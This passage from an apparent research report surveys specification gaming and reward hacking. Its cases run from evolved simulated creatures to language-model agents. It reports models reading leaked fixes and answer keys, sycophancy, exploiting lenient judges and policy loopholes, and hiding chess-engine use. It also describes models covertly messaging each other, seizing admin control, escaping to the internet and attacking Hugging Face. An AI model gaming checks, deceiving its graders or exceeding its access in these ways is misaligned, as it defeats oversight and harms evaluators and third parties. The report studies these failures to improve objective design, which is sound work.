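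Feldt had not foreseen the overflow, but he had expected the problem to take many generations, so he distrusted the nearly perfect solutions that appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. A designer with no such expectation might have published the brake. Feldt looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then suspected the simulator.

Another experiment in automated program repair scored candidate programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, though their code was plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. The test code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare with, so that program and all its peers scored perfectly.

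GenProg's makers came close to predicting this in 2009, when they advised using a sandbox. But they warned that deletion could harm the user's machine, not that it could be a way to pass the tests. To foresee that, a designer would have had to consider the deletion together with how the test code handles a missing file, and these are usually separate concerns.

### What a game turns out to allow

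OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders received +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes six successive strategies that the agents learned, including hiders building shelters out of boxes, seekers climbing in over ramps, and hiders putting the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.

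Baker and colleagues believed that this ramp defence would be the last stage, but seekers surprised them by learning to climb onto a box, take hold of it and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they stood on the ground, and a box they held moved with them. OpenAI writes that agents used strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

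It is debatable whether riding a box is a loophole, since nobody had asked for realistic physics and Baker and colleagues counted the behaviour among the six strategies. Other behaviour was clearly unwelcome. In rare cases hiders ran away with a box forever, unless the designers penalised them for leaving the play area, and some hiders used errors in the contact physics to get rid of the ramps.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) applied a simple evolution strategy to eight Atari games that reinforcement-learning researchers use as a benchmark. One was Q\*bert, whose hero hops around a pyramid of platforms. They had built neither the game nor its scoring system. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.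 The previous best had been around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that this happened "for a reason unknown to us". Lehman and colleagues add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug either, even after decades of play.

Even someone testing the trained network could easily have missed the bug. The network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games because small differences at the start kept it from triggering the bug. A tester who watched three games would have had about a 40% chance of seeing nothing odd.

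Another Q\*bert network shows how hard it can be to say where a flaw lies. It repeatedly lured an enemy to the edge of the platforms and jumped off, and the enemy followed it to its death. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player lost a life by jumping, but the points for the enemy earned a new one. If so, the game worked as programmed and the flaw was in the score, as in CoastRunners. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, describe the same behaviour and points but write that a known bug stops the game from counting the player's death.

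### Tests with the answers nearby

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives a language model a real bug from an open-source project and checks the repair by running tests. Each bug has already been fixed in later versions of the code. NIST, the US government's standards agency, tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Background* recounts that in 2025 users of the benchmark discovered that some AI agents were finding information from those later versions in the project history supplied with the task.

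CAISI found a related problem in its own logs. It had left internet access on so that agents could install the software a task required. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, OpenAI's o3 used that access in two of 498 tasks to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. Hamin and Edelman report that such solutions make up at least 0.1% of CAISI's logs for the benchmark. On the related SWE-bench Pro, however, Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that one 2026 model had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes.

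The makers of SWE-bench had foreseen this problem and written code to remove the later history, which they wrongly believed was sufficient. They had also read many records of what agents did, but only more recent models seem to have used the loophole. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter set-up that deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access to prevent cheating. At least some evaluators therefore saw and closed both routes, though they may have done so only after other people's problems became known.

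A fix copied from a newer version does repair the bug, and a programmer who checked for one at work would be doing the job well. Copying is a loophole only because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work out a repair that nobody has written yet. NIST therefore judges such cases by what the evaluator intended, not by whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better.

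BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, so it cannot block internet access. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from and then looked for the answer key. Rogero reports two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. The key was encoded, so somebody had expected that a person or a program might come across it. It was less obvious that a model would recognize the test from a question and search for the key.

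The effect on the score was small. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run. When it removed the leaked answers and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent run, an improved detection system found three unintended solutions that the original had missed.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and of several other victims. The models were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

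### Are these just bugs?

One could set aside most of this section as evidence about software quality, since every large program has bugs and a programmer who overlooks an overflow has not misread an objective. The repairs seem to support that view. Sims changed how his simulator computed motion, Cheney's team changed the time step, and neither had to change the score. If asked beforehand, Feldt would have said, correctly, that a brake should put little stress on the pilot.

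This is a fair point about the wording of the objectives, but the designers also needed to know what behaviour the objective would produce, and that depends on the bugs. The objective determines which bugs matter most. In 1996 David Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution took five times as long as before, but the arm still reached the point by whipping its elbow round so that the whole robot turned. That bug made a high score harder to reach, so it couldn't be exploited. Feldt's overflow made a high score easier to reach, so although it might have occurred only once in a great many landings in ordinary use, selection for low recorded force made it the normal way to land.

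The problem also occurs without a simulator. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits directly on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations he had a perfect solution, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off parts not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts had influenced it electromagnetically. There was no programming error, but evolution had used properties of the chip that engineers normally design around and ignore, and the objective did not rule this out.

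The objection holds better for some cases than for others. In the cases of the aircraft brake and the deleted files, the grader received a false report. The force was not zero and the output was not correct, so a person who had approved the goal of a gentle landing would not have got one. Those cases show how easily a measurement can fail, but they provide little evidence about whether gentle landings are a good goal. In the noughts-and-crosses tournament, the report was true. The opponents did lose, so anyone who had approved the goal of winning got what they approved. The copied repairs also worked, and the seekers on their boxes did find the hiders. A better grader would not have helped in these three cases, because the results were real and the designers had only failed to foresee how they would be achieved.

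Anyone judging a goal must also judge the environment in which a system will pursue it. "Win the match" is harmless when the competing programs can handle any legal move, but it leads to crashed computers when they cannot. Reading the goal more carefully would not reveal the difference, because the wording is the same in both cases. A person judging an AI system's stated goal would face the same problem, but would know the real world far better than Sims or Cheney knew a newly written simulator. They would know, for example, that real water does not give a swimmer free energy for twitching. However, a simulator is small enough for one team to inspect line by line, while the surroundings of current AI agents include the web and other people's software, which nobody can read through in advance.

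## Objectives applied by human judges, by models or through rules in ordinary words

Sims did not know everything about his simulator, but he could read his fitness function. When a person or a language model does the scoring, the designer writes an instruction for the judge but cannot read the objective itself, because the instruction only partly determines how the judge scores each attempt. The optimiser favours whatever the judge scores highly, which may not be what the instruction describes.

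These objectives resemble a stated goal more closely than any others do, because the designer writes them in ordinary sentences. Hardly anyone would object to one like "grasp the object" or "be playful".

For judges that are language models, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the gap as a sum:

$$J(x, y, \mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

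Here $J$ is the score that the judge gives to an answer $y$ to a request $x$, using a rubric $\mathcal{R}$, which is a written list of criteria. The answer's real quality is $r_{\text{true}}$, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases (towards long or flattering answers, for example), and $\epsilon$ is random error. Training can raise $B$ by producing more of whatever the judge is biased towards, but it can do little to exploit random error, which favours no particular behaviour. The designer writes $\mathcal{R}$ but does not see $B$. The formula slightly understates designers' errors because it has no term for an incomplete rubric.

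### A claw in front of the camera

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the written reward with people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences and showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors picked the better clip of each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network called a reward model then learned to give every moment of behaviour a number, so that the clips people preferred had higher totals. If two clips have totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

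$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

When the reward model scores one clip 1 point above another, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time. A 3-point lead raises this to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The optimiser maximises the reward model's scores, so two steps separate the task description from the objective. The contractors interpret the description, and the network then estimates their preferences.

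This method has advantages over writing a reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. Krakovna and colleagues write that people often find it easier to recognise an outcome than to specify it.

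Recognising an outcome requires seeing it, though. In another task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. It learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A camera places a point at sideways position $x$, height $y$ and distance $z$ at the picture position

$$\left(\frac{f x}{z}, \frac{f y}{z}\right)$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. Halving all three coordinates leaves the picture position unchanged, so a claw halfway to the object can cover the same spot as a claw that touches it. The nearer claw looks larger, but a judge who glances at a short clip may not notice.

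Everyone had understood that the goal was to grasp the object, but the robot had instead learned to appear, from one particular camera, to be grasping it. The researchers left the goal unchanged and added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

It is unclear whether anyone expected the claw's behavior. OpenAI warns that the method is only as good as the evaluators' sense of what looks correct, and this warning covers that kind of failure. But it appears in the same post as the claw example, so OpenAI may have written it in response to what the claw did.

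### An update that users liked

Users can be the judges too. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which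 had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

Giving a useful signal more weight can make an objective favor flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.82. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80. The signals themselves haven't changed, and both still measure something the designer wants.

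Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The company also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old version (an A/B test). These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update because the users' signals were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

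The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because its results came from much the same judges as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But no test before the release tracked sycophancy, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Testers did notice that the model seemed "slightly off", which the scores had not shown, but they were reacting to the finished model rather than foreseeing a problem. Their remark must have seemed a weak reason to stop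 a release.

### Goblins

Until March 2026, Nerdy was one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. OpenAI instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It was to promote truth, science and critical thinking with passion, undercut pretension through playful language, and acknowledge, analyse and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins.

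The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the investigators to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

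A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

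OpenAI published the instruction given to the model but not the grader's instruction, so outsiders cannot check whether its wording hinted at any of this. Someone reading only the published instruction might well have predicted some overused whimsy, which would count as foreseeing the kind of problem, but it is hard to see how they could have predicted goblins rather than puns or wizards. Reading a few scored answers might not have helped much, because the preference was only a tendency and did not appear at all in nearly a quarter of the datasets.

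Goblins also appeared in answers to users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as mentions rose in training with the instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop that can amplify such a habit. Some rewarded answers contain the habit, the model produces more of them, and developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for it to imitate in later training. The examples prepared for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

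Even a designer who knew exactly what the grader rewarded would have been surprised by the spread, because they would have predicted goblins only for the small group who had picked Nerdy.

Roughly four months passed between the first measurement and the personality's retirement in mid-March. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions. One reason for the delay is that no test score fell and no training metric looked odd, which are the usual signs of a fault. A single mention of a goblin was also harmless and could even be charming. OpenAI needed two investigations to learn what it was rewarding, even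 though it had the reward, the training data and the model.

### Judges that pass an empty answer

Some language-model judges only decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, built at Meta, in which AI agents use the apps on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with the corresponding action in a reference solution. It requires an exact match for items such as the identity of an email, and uses a language model to judge whether two versions of free text are equivalent.

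When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as a reward function, the agent found a loophole in search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. It learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The judge passed a message that announced the result but then gave a long series of nested conditions and never named anybody. Froger and colleagues write that such outputs "overwhelmed" the judge, and that adding a general check on style stopped the behaviour in later experiments.

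They also tested the verifier by altering correct solutions in ways that should or should not affect the verdict, but note that these tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it passed were real successes. Those attempts came from agents working on the benchmark's tasks, apparently without having trained against the verifier. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the verifier would judge the strange messages that training might produce.

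Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how weak such evidence can be. They submitted worthless answers to judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference. One judge, a small model that its makers had specially trained for the task, accepted a single opening brace as correct on 63% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. The model it was built from accepted them on 13% and 37%. The specially trained judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 0.979 against 0.933. Yet when Lyu and colleagues trained a model on hard problems against each judge, the model exploited the specially trained judge in all three runs and the other judge in only one.

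To predict which worthless answer a model will exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiply two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them that take the worthless form before training, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts that form. With 256 answers per step, a form that makes up 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. The form with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the form with the highest FPR came first in only 6.

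The experiment was somewhat artificial. The untrained model hardly ever produced these answers (19 times in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training. Still, a designer who wanted to make this prediction would need to measure both the judge and the model, because they can't get either number from the instruction to compare an answer with a reference.

Designers can try to limit the judge's discretion by writing more detailed instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A training judge decided which criteria an answer met, and three stronger models that were not used in training checked its decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited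 criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

The rubrics themselves were also flawed, and a better judge did not fix that. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the model after training when applying the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when asked for an overall opinion without it. Training had improved completeness, but factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined.

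Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' structure was responsible, though their evidence is correlational. Many criteria gave credit for including particular content, and every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight. A longer answer that made more claims therefore had more chances to earn credit, and no criterion subtracted points for a false claim. This resembles the flaw in GenProg's sorting test, although here the designers wrote out their requirements in plain language and a competent judge applied them.

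### A permitted way to change a flight

In the remaining two cases, the AI system read the rule itself and had to decide what the rule allowed. The first case comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark by the company Sierra that tests models as customer service agents. In its airline section, the airline's policy forbids changes to the flights of a basic economy booking, and the benchmark treats refusal as the correct response.

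Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways to help customers anyway. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification. The other relied on the policy letting every passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy, and letting passengers in other cabins change flights. The model upgraded the customer, changed the flights, and sometimes moved the customer back down afterwards.

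Both routes used loopholes in the airline's policy. By this report's definition, they were not loopholes in the objective, because the benchmark marked them as failures. Anthropic judged the cabin route rather differently in two documents from November 2025. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that clever ways round intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model's system card calls the same route a path to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent, and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

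The right verdict depends on why the airline has the rule. If the airline forbids changes to make customers pay for flexibility, a customer who upgrades and then changes flights has paid, and the reading is fair. If the customer then moves back to basic economy and is refunded the fare difference, the rule no longer achieves anything, and the same steps look like an exploit. The policy does not give the reason for the rule, so its wording does not settle which verdict is right.

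Neither clause looks careless by itself. The loophole appears only when someone applies one after the other, and even a policy with ten permitted actions has 1,000 possible sequences of three.

Anthropic found that clearer wording removed the behaviour. The new text stated that the policy was intended to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one. This kind of repair is easier for a designer than most, because they can forbid the outcome without listing the routes to it. However, the new text may forbid too much. Read literally, it could also prevent a customer who upgraded for comfort from changing flights when they later needed to.

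The flaw also distorted the benchmark. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic fixed these loopholes and other faults in the set-up and grading, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%.

### Chess and "your ability"

In November 2026, Hoang repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", meant to measure how well the model could beat the best chess algorithms. It listed Python and a chess library as available and did not prohibit chess engines, which are programs that calculate strong moves. Only a win scored. Astra used the engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output.

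Hoang wondered whether this was cheating, because a model that its developer has trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. So Hoang linked the phrase to a definition of one's own ability as working things out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

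The result counts in Astra's favour. Only wins earned anything, so a system that would use any available means to score would have ignored the definition. Five games is a small sample, and a model that still used the engine 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. But when Hoang instead replaced "ability" with "own reasoning", without any definition, Astra used the engine in only 1 of 10 games.

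Even so, the original behaviour looks more like an exploit than a fair reading. The prompt stated its purpose, and a game in which Stockfish chooses the moves mostly measures Stockfish's ability. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. The definition may also have done more than remove an ambiguity, since telling the model to rely on itself and its own mind comes close to banning outside help. The experiment therefore shows that Astra followed a clearer rule, but not how it had interpreted the vaguer one. Astra's failure to mention the engine is suspicious, though it might have seen no need to if it believed the engine was allowed.

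Hoang describes the original prompt as a honeypot, a trap meant to tempt the model into cheating, so Hoang had foreseen the loophole of using an engine. The effect of the wording was harder to predict. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games apiece. Astra never used the engine when the linked definition contained the phrase "Your own reasoning", but used it in 3 of 10 games when the phrase was "Your own knowledge". That difference could be chance, but either way Hoang learned which wording worked by running the games.

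In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long objected that people who use AI for practical purposes need to know before they ask that it will do what they intend. Hoang could search for a better phrase because the unwanted behaviour was already known and easy to detect in the logs. Someone who writes an instruction for a new task has neither advantage.

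## Loopholes found after the designer had been warned

A designer who has just repaired an objective is better placed to foresee loopholes than one who starts from nothing. They know that the optimiser exploits loopholes, have examined one closely, and have had a reason to ask what else could go wrong. If they miss a loophole in the repaired objective, that is stronger evidence about their foresight than the first miss, because inattention can't explain it.

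This evidence is still imperfect, because the accounts rarely record how long designers thought about a repair, and a designer annoyed by one exploit may think only about stopping that one.

### Two ways to score without jumping

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, much like Sims's, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, and occasionally a tall tower that did nothing. A uniform tower's centre of gravity is halfway up, so a tower one metre tall scores 50 cm by standing still.

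Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scores nothing, because its bottom block stays where it is. In the next experiments, some extremely tall creatures scored almost ten times as high as before. The scores surprised Krcah, so he looked at what the creatures were doing. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot of an upside-down pole is about as high as the pole is long, so a 70 cm pole would be enough to score ten times as much as a 7 cm jump.

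The repair worked on the tower as Krcah intended. But a tall body helped under both measures, and he had seen warnings of this in both his own first experiment and the work by Sims that he was building on, where tall creatures had scored well by falling over. Copying Sims's precaution of letting each creature collapse first might not have helped, though, because Krcah's pole apparently stood until it kicked.

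With hindsight it is easy to write a better measure. Let $z_i(t)$ be the height of the underside of block $i$ at time $t$, and let $b$ be the block that starts lowest. Krcah's second score was roughly the first of these expressions, and the second is an alternative:

$$\max_t \; z_b(t) \qquad\qquad \max_t \, \min_i \; z_i(t)$$

The alternative gives credit only when every block is off the ground at once. The tower scores zero, and so does the pole as long as its head rests on the floor. This measure would still have rewarded Sims's jumpers, which a collision bug threw into the air. There is no record of whether Krcah closed his second loophole.

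### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. They could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop their replication from speeding up. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent.

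Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. After some confusion, Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked dead in the test but replicated faster than their ancestors in the population.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment, so that organisms could not recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms had evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test and therefore surviving.

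The test was weak against this because a mutant was tested only once, but its descendants kept the benefit. Suppose a task raises the number of offspring per generation by 20%, and performing it half the time raises the number by about 10%. The test removes half of these mutants at the start. If no further mutations occur, the descendants of the rest make up that loss in a little over seven generations, since $1.1^7 \approx 1.95$, and are ahead from then on.

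Finally, Ofria succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This rule measured replication rates in the population where he wanted to hold them constant, whereas the isolated test had sampled an organism's behaviour once, outside that population.

Someone auditing Ofria's original test could have found both exploits. Performing a task half the time would have worked from the beginning, but playing dead on familiar inputs evolved first because it passed every time. Even a complete list of the loopholes in Krcah's original measure would have left out the somersault, because only the revised measure rewarded raising a foot.

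### Carbon atoms and sleeping programs

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the fitness function was the energy this model computed. The evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team replied that their model had not covered that case.

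Suppose a model of carbon adds up an energy for each pair of atoms and, by mistake, treats two atoms at zero distance like one ordinary bond. In a buckyball, each of the 60 atoms has three bonded neighbours, which makes 90 bonds. If all 60 atoms are placed at a single point instead, the model counts every pair as a bond, which makes $60 \times 59 / 2 = 1{,}770$, nearly 20 times as many. People who check the model against real carbon will never come across the mistake, because real atoms do not sit on top of each other.

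The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point, and Punch's team ran evolution again. It still found structures with very low energy, but these structures broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

The designers knew carbon well, and they had learned from the first failure that the search would leave the region where anyone had checked their model. They repaired one spot in the model. Nobody found out whether a third version would have been good enough.

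A precaution can also be the source of a loophole. GenProg's makers had warned in 2009 that altered programs might run forever. In one GenProg project, the fitness function therefore limited how much processor time a program could use. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, using almost no processor time. The designers had foreseen the hazard, but they needed a limit on elapsed time to catch both looping and sleeping programs. Lehman and colleagues write that in this and their other GenProg examples, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

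### Asking a model not to cheat

The designer of an objective for a language model can leave the grader as it is and ask the model not to exploit it, an option Krcah and Ofria lacked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this in June 2025 on a script-writing task, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
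| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The rise to 95% may mean little. Every percentage is a multiple of five, which is consistent with METR making 20 attempts with each wording. If so, the rise is from 16 attempts to 19, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. It is harder to attribute to chance that none of the four instructions brought the rate below 70%. They made little difference even though whoever wrote them knew about the exploit and could address the model in plain English.

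One possible reason is that the model did not consider its actions cheating. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which Thaman takes as a sign that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If so, models would not apply an instruction that relies on the word "cheat" to those exploits. However, these results are for models from mid-2025. In Hoang's chess test of November 2026, a defined phrase did stop GPT-6 Astra from using an engine, at least over a few games.

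### The same shortcut by other routes

Alibaba's Qwen team knew from others' work about the SWE-bench leak, in which agents look up a repair that already exists. Before training its model by reinforcement learning, the team removed the later project history in the standard way. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) states that many new ways of reward hacking still emerged in the later stages of training. The agents had begun to fetch the missing material from outside, which the team believed nobody had reported before.

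Cutting off the network would have stopped the reward hacking, but agents also need the network for legitimate work. The team instead wrote a rule that blocks commands of a certain form and notifies the agent that the action is prohibited. People who then read the agents' attempts found that reward hacking had effectively disappeared.

The second repair worked, as far as anyone could tell. But it covers only the forms of the loophole that its designers thought of, and they wrote it only after watching the agents.

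The standard fix was apparently enough for another team. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same leak and reports that, after adopting SWE-bench's official solution, the team repeatedly confirmed that its model did not reward hack at all. However, in an experiment on the unrepaired set-up, the team had measured the problem by counting keywords associated with the known trick. If it checked the repair the same way, it could have missed routes like those the Qwen team saw.

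According to Rogero, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software management system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the models' administrator access, patched the flaws they had used and continued training. Although OpenAI now had a clear warning about the system, the models found another way to communicate through it within days. Shortly afterwards, they broke out onto the internet and began the attacks on Hugging Face.

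### More loopholes than people could fix

Krcah had to watch for loopholes in only one fitness function, while a company that trains a large language model has to do so in a great many environments. Each environment has its own tasks, tools and grader, and the company keeps adding more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how this went wrong.

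Anthropic had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it had noticed only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. Even so, in February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic changed the environments and went back to a version of the model from before it had learned these habits.

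By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide about each flagged environment, and reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". Part of the problem was volume. If a company adds 100 environments a week, 10 of them are flawed and its staff can repair 8, the backlog grows by 2 a week even if every repair is perfect. Better foresight or slower production would reduce the number of flawed environments added each week.

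In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the software underneath them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and brought them back only once they were fixed. That figure includes ordinary faults, so it doesn't measure the rate of unforeseen loopholes, but it does show how many environments still had problems after a review designed to catch them.

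Some flaws survived this too. Human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training, and other flaws went undetected. After the July 2026 incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns.

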